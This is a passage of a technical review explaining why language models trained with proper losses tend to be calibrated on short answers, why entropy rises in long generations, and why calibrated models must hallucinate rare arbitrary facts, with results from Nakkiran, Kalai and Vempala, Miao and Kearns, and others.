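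Real networks are at best approximately calibrated, and they can't represent every possible adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues therefore also prove an approximate version for smooth adjustments, which change similar predictions by similar amounts. For the Brier loss,

$$(\text{calibration error})^2 \;\le\; \text{largest possible reduction in loss} \;\le\; 2 \times \text{calibration error}$$

where the calibration error is a smoothed measure without bins. If no smooth adjustment can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. Similar bounds hold for cross-entropy and for other proper losses whose bowl-shaped function *G* curves by at least some fixed amount everywhere. The spherical score also meets this condition.

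The argument therefore works for proper losses in general, but the Brier loss falls very little when a model corrects very small probabilities, such as those of rare tokens. If a yes/no forecast gives 70% to events that happen 60% of the time, correcting it lowers the average log loss by 0.023 and the average Brier loss by 0.020. If it gives 0.1% to events that happen 1% of the time, correcting it lowers the log loss by 0.014 but the Brier loss by only 0.00016.

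Nakkiran and colleagues say in their main text that the equivalence requires cross-entropy, but in an appendix they prove it for any proper loss, if the adjustment takes a form suited to that loss. Their theorem treats a whole response as one outcome. Scoring each token separately changes the Brier loss, though not the log loss, so the theorem doesn't show that a model trained with the Brier loss on each token, like the translation models of Shao and colleagues, would be semantically calibrated.

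### Why training should remove the easy errors

Minimizing a proper loss does not always produce calibration, even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed S-shaped curve. Half of the cases are negative, with a single input *x* spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, the two kinds are equally common, so the true probability of a positive case is 50%. The logistic regression that minimizes the log loss predicts about 79% at *x* = 0.9. Changing that prediction to 50% would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot represent that change.

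A deep network can represent a smooth adjustment to its own predictions, because a few extra layers are enough to compute one. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a developer who could noticeably improve a model by adding a layer would already have done so, and that gradient descent would probably have found the improvement anyway. They prove a bound for an idealized method that finds the best network under a penalty for complexity. If an adjustment never adds more than 1 to the complexity and the penalty per unit is λ, the calibration error under the Brier loss is at most √λ. Whether ordinary training behaves like this method is an open question.

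The argument also assumes that a model with low loss on its training data will have low loss on new data. This assumption failed for the overconfident image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested, which had almost memorized its training set. Developers of image classifiers mostly care about accuracy and often keep training while the loss on new images rises. Developers of language models track the loss on new text and stop before it rises, and many models see most of their training text only once.

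Language models face a further difficulty because they produce one token at a time. To make Paris less likely as an answer, a model has to change the probability of its very first token. Let *g* be the probability that the response will end up in the largest group if the model writes a particular token next. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the corrected probability of that token is proportional to

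$$p(\text{token}) \times \bigl(1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g\bigr)$$

In the example, $e^{\tau}$ is 0.643. A response that starts with "Paris" is certain to be in the largest group, so *g* is 1 and the factor is 0.643. If the response starts with "Rome", *g* is 0 and the factor is 1. After "It's", the answer is still 70% likely to be Paris, so *g* is 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, the probability of "Paris" falls by a seventh, the probability of "Rome" rises by a third, and the probability of "It's" stays the same.

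The correction is therefore simple if the network can already estimate how likely each answer is before it starts to write. It needs to predict only its own answer, which may be wrong. The full explanation has three steps with different levels of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a network can predict its own distribution of answers, it can easily learn the correction | Proof that a small added circuit can compute the correction, but no proof that training would find it |
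| If a correction is easy to learn, pretraining has already made it | Conjecture; a theorem from 2024 covers an idealized version |
| If no correction in the family lowers the loss, the model is semantically calibrated | Proof, in both directions |

### Testing the explanation

The explanation implies that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't imply this for chain-of-thought answers, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, because the model usually can't predict the result before reasoning. It also doesn't cover models tuned with rewards or preferences, since that training doesn't minimize a proper loss.

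Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. The datasets were GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). Each prompt contained five worked examples that led the model to answer with a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought. The team measured a smoothed version of ECE on up to 10,000 questions for each combination.

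Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. Three Qwen3 models show the typical pattern on competition mathematics, where lower values are better:

| Type of model and answer | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
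| Instruction-tuned, short phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

Model size had little effect on calibration. Even base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration did not improve with accuracy among base models. Earlier studies had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with size, so the result may depend on question format.

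The base models were underconfident in mathematics when they used chains of thought. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts on every question and makes a different mistake each time it fails. Its most common answer will almost always be right, but its confidence will be only 60%. This is roughly what happened on GSM8K.

Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. An overconfident model's calibration error can't be much larger than its error rate, so a calibration error of 0.95 means the model gave nearly the same answer every time and was almost always wrong. Such extreme values may be partly an artifact, because some Qwen models wrote out their reasoning when the prompt called for a short phrase. Nakkiran and colleagues excluded those responses, so the remaining ones may not be typical. It is less doubtful that instruction tuning worsens calibration. *Large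 Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised ECE by 13.1% on average, although it also raised accuracy.

A comparison of three related models gives more specific evidence about the loss. The first was the base model Mistral-7B, the second was trained further on demonstrations with cross-entropy, and the third had additional training on human preferences with a loss that is not proper. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

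Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether a model is calibrated when it can predict its own answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's final answer from the question alone. The add-on learned from the model's own responses, without information about which were correct. Across the five models and three answer styles, the worse the add-on's predictions were, the larger the model's calibration error tended to be. Both errors were high for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The test has only 15 data points from one dataset, so it can't rule out other explanations.

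Even where the explanation applies, it predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because a model that predicts text well also reproduces the mistakes in it.

### Long texts

The evidence for semantic calibration comes mainly from short answers, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out. Longer texts need a different measure because two articles or stories rarely have the same meaning. Entropy calibration compares a model's average log loss on its own texts with its average log loss on human texts. With *p* for the model and *q* for the distribution of human text, the model is entropy-calibrated if

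$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[-\log p(x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,[-\log p(x)]$$

The left side is the model's entropy. Generated text tends to be incoherent when the entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced this comparison and found that the entropy was too high in all four models they tested. The table gives both sides as perplexities:

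| Model and training data | Human text | The model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

The entropy started close to the log loss and rose as the generated text got longer. In training, the model always predicts the next token of a human text. When it generates text, it continues from its own output, and a mistake can lead to a context unlike anything in the training data.

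Cross-entropy barely penalizes this problem, just as it barely penalizes probability on nonsense. If an otherwise perfect model has a 0.1% chance at each token of switching to random tokens for good, its log loss on human text is only about 0.001 per token above the minimum, but 63% of its texts turn into gibberish within 1,000 tokens. Braverman and colleagues prove a general bound on the gap between entropy and log loss, but it doesn't rule out cases this bad. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, an excess loss of 0.001 per token already makes the bound larger than the highest possible entropy, so it guarantees nothing.

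Entropy calibration is also a form of local loss optimality. Suppose we raise the probability of every whole text to the power 1 + α and rescale. At α = 0, the slope of the log loss on human text with respect to α equals that loss minus the model's entropy, so if the entropy exceeds the loss, a small positive α lowers the loss. Braverman and colleagues prove that the best α makes the model entropy-calibrated without raising its log loss, but finding it exactly requires a sum over all possible texts.

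Models apparently don't learn this correction in training either. To apply it one token at a time, a model would have to predict how unpredictable the rest of the text would become after each candidate token. That is much harder than predicting whether a short answer will be "Paris", which may be why the same model can be calibrated on short answers and miscalibrated on long texts.

### Larger models and a possible correction

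*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested whether the problem goes away as models grow, using 19 base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising.

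For the articles and stories, the calibration error was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger had an error only about 11% smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so a model ten times larger had about half the error. The newer Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families improved somewhat faster with size than the older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect that this is due to changes in the training data, but most of the developers have not published the details.

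Their explanation is that rare items cause the derailments. In a simplified version, a model has seen *m* training tokens and goes off course whenever it writes one that it saw only once. Suppose that the frequency of the *i*-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^a$. The chance of writing a token seen only once is then proportional to

$$m^{1/a - 1}$$

If *a* is close to 1, as it usually is for ordinary prose, the exponent is close to zero, because a larger corpus keeps adding new rare words. Cao and colleagues measured *a* at 0.92 for the Wikipedia articles, 1.11 for the stories and 1.5 for the code. The formula predicts exponents of 0.09, −0.10 and −0.33, fairly close to the measured ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. All the models were trained with cross-entropy, so the study also can't show whether a loss that puts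 less weight on rare tokens would cause fewer derailments.

In practice, developers avoid the problem by truncating the distribution, lowering the temperature or tuning the model on instructions. Cao and colleagues found that a lower temperature and instruction tuning both reduced the entropy but raised the log loss on human text. They prove that this cost is avoidable in principle. Their procedure lowers the probability of tokens that would make the rest of the text less predictable:

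$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) \;\propto\; p(\text{token})^{1+\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha H}$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the rest of the text after that token, and the procedure fits a separate α for each position. If another network can predict *H* accurately, the corrected model is nearly entropy-calibrated, and its log loss on human text is no higher than before. But the procedure requires a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary token, which is about 50 million predictors for texts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

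EPIC, Ahmed and Singh's sampling method, is related to this procedure but more practical. It looks only a limited number of tokens ahead and uses upper and lower bounds on the entropy to rule out most candidates, so it estimates the entropy for only a handful of tokens at each step.

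## The theorem that calibrated language models must hallucinate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that calibration forces a language model to invent some kinds of facts. If 20% of the training documents state a fact that appears nowhere else in the corpus, a calibrated model must make up about 20% of the facts of that kind that it generates. The proof starts from a much older method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

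### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a birdwatcher records the first 20 birds she sees in her garden: 7 sparrows, 5 robins, 4 blackbirds, 2 wrens, 1 jay and 1 nuthatch. Other species may visit the garden now and then without turning up in her sample. If she takes each species' share of the sample as its probability, she wrongly gives these unseen species a probability of zero. Sampson makes this point in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* with a larger version of the example, using nightingales as the unseen species.

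Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out a better method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. They estimated the chance that the next observation is something new by the share of observations that appear exactly once in the sample:

$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{2}{20} = 10\%$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of species seen once and $n$ is the number of birds. To see why this works, we can remove one of the 20 birds at random and check whether its species is among the other 19. Only the jay and the nuthatch would be new, so the chance of a new species is exactly 2 in 20. The next bird to arrive is in almost the same position, but it follows 20 birds instead of 19.

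The missing mass is the total probability of everything the sample did not contain. On average, the Good–Turing estimate exceeds it by no more than 1/*n*. The method assumes only that the observations are independent and that the underlying distribution does not change. The University of Pennsylvania course notes *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* test it on transcripts of conversations. In the first 100,000 words, 2,748 words occurred only once, so the method predicts that about one in 36 of the following words will be new. The next 100,000 words contained 2,510 new ones, or about one in 40. Some shortfall is natural because fewer unseen words remain as new ones appear.

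For large samples, the estimate has a small absolute error. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's expected squared error is at most about 0.617/*n* for any distribution, so with a million observations it is typically off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But when the missing mass is tiny, the estimate can be wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator avoids this problem for every distribution.

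### A world of arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to a simplified world with a large but finite set of plausible statements, each either true or false. Their main example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, and when, where and why. The training corpus consists of *n* independent documents. Each document contains at most one of the statements, and any statement it contains is true. After training, the model writes documents without a prompt, and its hallucination rate is the share of these documents that contain a false statement.

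The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus, divided by the number of documents, *n*, rather than the number of distinct facts. Suppose that a million documents each state one fact. If 200,000 facts appear once and 100,000 appear eight times each, two-thirds of the distinct facts appear only once, but the monofact rate is 20%. Kalai and colleagues contrast Einstein's birthday, which many documents mention, with birthdays that appear only in a single obituary.

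Two further assumptions make the facts arbitrary:

- **Sparsity.** False statements greatly outnumber true ones. Somebody who had a tuna sandwich for lunch on Tuesday did not have any of the thousands of other possible lunches.
- **Regularity.** After training, every statement that the corpus did not contain is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in future text. Nothing in the corpus helps a model guess which unseen statements are facts.

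### Calibration for generated statements

The theorem uses a definition of calibration that applies to whole statements. Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average frequency of the group's statements in the text from which the corpus came. Nakkiran and colleagues instead compare a model's confidence in an answer with how often answers given with that confidence are right.

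Suppose four statements have true frequencies of 50%, 30%, 20% and 0%, and the last is false. A model that gives them probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% is perfectly calibrated, because the first two have an average true frequency of 40% and the last two have an average of 10%. But it generates the false statement 10% of the time.

For a model that is not calibrated, the size of the error is

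$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{B} |g(B) - p(B)|$$

where *B* runs over the groups, $g(B)$ is the model's total probability for the group and $p(B)$ is the true total. If the model had given the four statements 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, its miscalibration would be half of 10% + 10% + 0%, or 10%. In practice, researchers would have to combine similar probabilities into bins, and the theorem covers several ways of doing so.

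Measuring calibration on groups of whole statements avoids a problem with measuring it on single tokens. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is naturally calibrated on single tokens but rarely states a plausible falsehood, because it mostly writes gibberish.

### The bound and its proof

Let *R* be the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones, and let δ be the chance we accept that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ,

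$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3R}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

The proof combines an estimate of what is missing from the corpus with a limit on what the model can infer. If the monofact rate is 20%, the Good–Turing estimate implies that about 20% of future documents written by people will state facts that were not in the corpus.

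Calibration then forces the model to put about 20% of its probability on unseen statements. In each group, the model's total probability equals the true total. If every group contained only seen statements or only unseen ones, the model's total probability for unseen statements would equal the missing mass exactly. A mixed group can shift some probability from unseen facts to seen ones, because the model divides the group's total equally among its members. But unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones, so the expected shift is at most *R*.

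Finally, almost all unseen statements are false, and the model cannot tell which are true. Each unseen statement has the same chance of being true, which is at most *R*. The expected probability that the model puts on true unseen statements is therefore also at most *R*, no matter how it distributes its 20%, and the rest of that 20% is hallucination.

The last step turns these averages into a guarantee. Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its average, and applying it converts the two losses of *R* into the term 3*R*/δ. The square-root term covers the error in the Good–Turing estimate.

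With a million documents, 200,000 facts seen once and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the square root is 0.0054. The other terms depend on the kind of fact and on the model:

| False statements per true one | Miscalibration | Minimum hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 19.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 14.5% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 18.9% |
| 364 | 0% | 3.0% |

A calibrated model therefore errs on close to 20% of its generations when falsehoods are extremely numerous. The last row uses the ratio for birthdays, each of which has 364 wrong dates. There the term 3*R*/δ is 0.165, which removes most of the guarantee. This weakness comes from the proof technique and doesn't mean that models guess birthdays well. A later version of the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which also covers prompts and abstention, reduces this term to below 0.01 for birthdays but has a larger sampling term.

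A model can avoid hallucinating by being miscalibrated. For example, a model that only repeats random training documents never hallucinates in this world. But it puts all its probability on facts it has seen, which make up only about 80% of future text. Its miscalibration is therefore at least about 20%, which lowers the bound to zero.

The theorem holds for any training algorithm. Cross-entropy matters only through its effect on calibration, and a fairly low loss does not by itself mean that a model hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its log loss on a document is at most log 100, or 4.6, higher than the ordinary model's. For a thousand-token document, that is less than 0.005 per token. But this model is badly miscalibrated, and just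 making "yay" less likely would lower its loss.

### Why the bound cannot be much higher

Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. With a monofact rate of 20%, it picks a random unseen statement 20% of the time and a random fact from the corpus the other 80%. All seen facts have the same probability, as do all unseen statements, so grouping statements by probability gives at most two groups. The model's total probabilities for the seen and unseen statements are 80% and 20%, which match the true totals up to the error in the Good–Turing estimate. With a million documents, its miscalibration is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence. Its hallucination rate is at most 20%, because every false statement it makes comes from the unseen set.

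This would be a terrible language model, because it would mention Einstein's birthday no more often than the birthday of someone with a single obituary. But its existence proves that calibration alone cannot force a hallucination rate much above the monofact rate. If a real calibrated model hallucinates more often than that, the excess must have another cause.

### How the assumptions compare with real text

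Most people use language models with prompts, which can make hallucination more or less common than in the theorem's unprompted setting. If a prompt contains all the relevant facts, the model doesn't need to invent any. If a user asks for the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami, an example Kalai and Vempala made up, every completion except a refusal is false. The monofact rate of a corpus therefore cannot predict how often a chatbot will be wrong in ordinary use.

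Assuming that the training data is true makes the result stronger, since a model can also learn falsehoods from its corpus. It is less clear that assuming one fact per document is harmless, because real documents contain many overlapping facts. For example, a document saying that someone had lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday also implies that she has eaten there. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that having several facts in a document might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case the bound would not apply.

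The monofact rate estimates the missing mass only when repetitions in the corpus reflect how often people independently state a fact. This is a problem for real corpora, because web pages copy one another and developers remove many of the copies before training. Duplicating every document would reduce the monofact rate to zero without adding any information, and removing every repetition of every fact would raise it to 100%. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, avoided this problem by testing the bound on data they generated themselves.

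Regularity is the strongest assumption. Even birthdays violate it, because once a corpus has given a person's birthday, the other 364 dates are certainly wrong. Kalai and Vempala allow for limited violations. If the likeliest unseen statement is at most *r* times as likely to be true as the average one, and the same limit holds for expected frequencies, the term 3*R*/δ becomes *r* times as large. If the corpus lacks half of all birthdays, *r* is about 2, which eliminates the 3% guarantee in the table. People with predictable habits cause larger violations. If somebody eats the same lunch every day, the model can learn the pattern and correctly state what they ate on days the corpus doesn't mention.

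### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Arithmetic is an extreme case of such a pattern. The statement that 17 is less than 252,395 may be missing from every corpus, but a model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that it is true and that the reverse is false. The proof requires every unseen statement to have the same small chance of being true, which is not the case here. The missing mass of arithmetic does not force any errors, however large it is, so Kalai and Vempala exclude systematic facts of this kind from their set of statements. Models do make mistakes in arithmetic, but the theorem does not explain them.

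*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) makes the role of such patterns more precise without assuming calibration. It shows that true training data alone cannot guarantee that a learner avoids hallucination. In the proof, the learner must choose between two candidate models, one that almost never states a falsehood and one that always does. For any learning method and any amount of data, there is a case in which the learner picks the bad model at least a third of the time. But if the facts follow a rule from a sufficiently simple family, and the learner is given that family in advance, it can generate new statements with a low error rate. The family must have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns it can fit, and the learner must be free to produce any distribution rather than choose from a fixed list of models.

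The theorem does little to explain why language models invent references to books and articles. Titles are arbitrary, in that no rule determines which ones exist, but even papers that nobody cites usually appear on a CV, an institution's website and several indexes. Few references are therefore monofacts, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent them. Yet models were notorious for doing so when the paper was written. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, because a model has to store references along with everything else in its corpus.

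### Innovation instead of calibration

Since the theorem applies only to models that are close to calibrated, a developer might hope to prevent hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is not enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. In the same simplified world, every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data contains no false statements. They prove that the converse almost always holds too: if the innovation rate is above zero,

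$$\Pr[\text{the model hallucinates}] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{K}{|U|}$$

where *K* is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of unseen ones. The proof takes any unseen statement that the model might generate. By sparsity and regularity, its chance of being true is at most $K/|U|$. With a thousand true statements and a million unseen ones, the model has at least a 99.9% chance of being one that hallucinates.

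A calibrated model innovates whenever there is any missing mass, so the new condition is weaker than the one in the original theorem. But "hallucinates" here means only that some false statement has a probability above zero. A softmax gives every text some probability, so any ordinary language model meets this condition, as Kalai and Vempala had already pointed out. How often a model hallucinates is the more important question, and Das and Srivastava give two answers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

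$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

For statements with 364 false versions for each true one, the factor in parentheses is about 0.945 at 95% confidence. If 20% of a model's statements are new, at least 18.9% of its statements are hallucinations, whether or not the model is calibrated. This bound is far above the 3% in the table because the small term now scales down the innovation rate instead of being subtracted from the monofact rate.

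Their other bound holds with the higher probability of $1 - K/|U|$ but guarantees much less:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{innovation rate}}{K+1}$$

If a model gives no unseen statement more than 1/(*K* + 1) of the innovation rate, the true ones, of which there are at most *K*, get at most *K*/(*K* + 1) of it, and false ones get at least 1/(*K* + 1). If the model gives one unseen statement more than this share, that statement is almost certainly false. With a million true statements, however, the bound guarantees only that about a millionth of the innovation rate goes to false ones.

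### Why more data alone does not solve the problem

Kalai and Vempala proved one version of their theorem without assuming that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies. Its error term grows with the size of the corpus, so with enough documents the theorem no longer guarantees any hallucination. This left open whether a large corpus could prevent hallucination even in a model that kept generating new statements. Das and Srivastava's rate bounds rule this out because neither depends on the size of the corpus. In a world of sparse, arbitrary facts, a new statement is almost always false, however many true ones the model was trained on.

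More data can still help, because the missing mass shrinks as a corpus grows, leaving a calibrated model less probability to put on unseen statements. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a different setting, in which a model gives one fixed answer to each input. It proves that the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as desired with enough good data and a suitable algorithm. The proof assumes nothing about the structure of language or facts, so the data must in effect cover nearly all the inputs likely to occur.

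Lowering the monofact rate substantially may take an impossible amount of data. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common fact is proportional to $1/i^{1.1}$, similar to what Cao and colleagues measured for the words in short stories. By their formula, ten times as much data would lower the monofact rate by only about a fifth. Reducing it from 20% to 2% would take 100 billion times as much data.

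A model in this world can avoid hallucination completely only if it stops saying new things. Looking facts up in a database enlarges the set of known facts but doesn't change this conclusion. Das and Srivastava treat the model and its database as a single system, which still hallucinates if it goes beyond what either contains. They suggest that feedback on which statements are true could help a model keep saying new things with fewer errors, but their theory doesn't include such feedback.

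The conclusion also depends on regularity, which leaves a model almost no chance of discovering anything true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) replaces this assumption with one that suits science better, namely that the training data makes some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true. If each of these statements has a 10% chance of being true, a model that generates them will average one discovery for every nine hallucinations. If the chance is 50%, the ratio is one to one.

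Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. The higher this share, the more often the models found materials that were new to a public database. For one model, they also counted errors on held-out materials from the same version of the database as the training examples. Correct new formulas and hallucinated ones both became more common as the share increased.

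## Experiments on rare facts and fabricated answers

Miao and Kearns tested the theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, February 2026). They used small sets of facts in which they knew every true statement and controlled how often each one appeared. Other researchers have used real training data to compare how often a fact occurs with how often models get it right.

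### Film facts with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns took 20,000 true statements from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They drew the number of copies of each statement from a Pareto distribution, so a few statements had many copies and most had few. They sampled a training set from these copies. Changing the shape of the distribution changed the monofact rate. They trained bigram models, which choose each item by counting what followed the previous item in the training set. They counted any generated statement that was not on the list of true statements as a hallucination.

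In an early version of the experiment, with 5,000 training statements, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 45% as the monofact rate rose from 0% to 80%. In the published version, with 10,000 statements, it rose from about 0% to 50% as the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%. When the numbers of copies came from a Gaussian distribution instead, the monofact rate stayed between about 70% and 90%, and its relationship with hallucination was much weaker.

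The models' hallucination rate of 45% is well below the monofact rate of 80%, so the theorem implies that they were badly calibrated. With 5,000 statements and 95% confidence, the sampling term in the bound is about 8 percentage points, so the miscalibration is at least 27 points. This is consistent with the same study's finding that miscalibration was low only when the monofact rate was low.

The bigram models also hallucinated for a reason that the theorem does not cover. They predict each item from only the previous one, so if a director made two films, a model can start with the cast of one and finish with the genre and year of the other. Miao and Kearns found that models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less when other factors were equal. A counting model that used all the preceding items could only repeat its training statements, so it would never hallucinate. The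 experiment therefore shows that rare facts and hallucination increase together, but the errors come partly from how few preceding items the models use.

They also tested Google's Gemini by putting more than 1,000 invented statements in its prompt and asking it for new ones. Each statement combined six made-up items, including a ten-digit number and a random string of characters. Over 100 rounds, hallucination rose consistently as the monofact rate of the prompt's statements went from 10% to 90%. Because Gemini's parameters did not change, this is evidence about how a trained model imitates examples, not about pretraining.

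### Selective upweighting

Because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate, Miao and Kearns tried to reduce hallucination by making their models less calibrated. Their method, selective upweighting, repeated a small part of the training data so that the model became overconfident in the facts in it. This left the set of known facts unchanged, and they still calculated the monofact rate from the original data.

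Two films by the same director illustrate how this works in a bigram model. If the training set has one statement about each film and the statements share only the director, the model starts with each film half the time. It predicts each item only from the one before it, so after the director it produces either ending with equal probability, and half of its statements mix the two films. If the training set instead has ten copies of the first film's statement and one of the second's, the model uses the first film's beginning with probability 10/11 and, independently, its ending with probability 10/11. Then 2 × 10/11 × 1/11, or 17%, of its statements mix the films. With ten copies of each statement, the rate would be 50% again.

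The experiments followed the same pattern. In the early version, duplicating 312 of the 5,000 statements sharply increased miscalibration and reduced hallucination by up to half, with the largest reductions at high monofact rates. As the number of duplicated statements approached 5,000, both measures returned to their original levels.

Miao and Kearns describe the start of this curve inconsistently. In their published methods, they write that miscalibration and hallucination at first rise together, but in their results they report that hallucination fell. Either would be compatible with the theorem, which sets only a minimum hallucination rate. If the monofact rate is 40% and miscalibration rises from 10% to 20%, that minimum falls from 30% to 20%, ignoring the small terms. Miscalibration lowers the actual rate only if the model moves probability toward true statements. A model that already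 hallucinates 35% of the time could become less calibrated and still hallucinate more, if it moved probability toward false statements.

The published version extends the test to transformers fine-tuned on biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%. In their introduction, Miao and Kearns describe the reductions as significant in six of eight settings, but the significance test in their results compares miscalibration, so the finding is weaker evidence about hallucination than it first appears. Timing also mattered, since upweighting in the last stage of training raised hallucination in GPT-2.

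These results are relevant to deduplication, in which developers remove repeated passages from a corpus to prevent models from memorizing them word for word and to improve performance on new text. Miao and Kearns suggest that developers could put selected duplicates back during post-training. Every training statement in their experiments was true. Developers who repeated web documents would also have to check them for accuracy, because repeating a false statement would make the model more confident in it.

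Upweighting also reduces variety. In the example with ten copies, ten of every eleven statements the model makes start with the first film. Reducing variety does not always improve accuracy. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves, in an abstract setting, that for some families of languages an algorithm can cover only a certain share of the true language, no matter how many errors it makes, and cannot reduce its error rate below a certain level, even if it covers very little of the language.

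Selective upweighting changes the training distribution but leaves the loss function unchanged. Ten copies of a statement contribute ten times as much to the total loss as one copy, so any strictly proper loss would be minimized by the altered distribution. The upweighted model is miscalibrated only relative to the original data.

### How often real training data mentions a fact

The best-known evidence from natural text comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched several pretraining corpora for documents that could help a model answer trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They then prompted models with four sample questions and answers, followed by the test question.

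BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training corpus had ten documents relevant to the question and more than 55% when it had 10,000. The gap was not simply due to the rare questions being harder, because people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents caused the difference by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full web corpus and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Those documents made up about 30% of the corpus. Without them, accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so accuracy had little room to fall.

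The curve is not a direct test of the theorem, which concerns text generated without a prompt. The document counts are also rough, because only a third of the 300 matching documents that Kandpal and colleagues read contained enough information to answer the question. The theorem also doesn't predict a gradual improvement between ten documents and 10,000, because it allows a model to remember everything it has seen even once. Limited memory is a more likely cause of these errors.

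Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. Extrapolating from the BLOOM family, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (They give 10<sup>15</sup> in their introduction.) The larger estimate is for a model nearly six million times the size of the largest one they measured, so it is more a description of how little added size helped in 2022 than a forecast.

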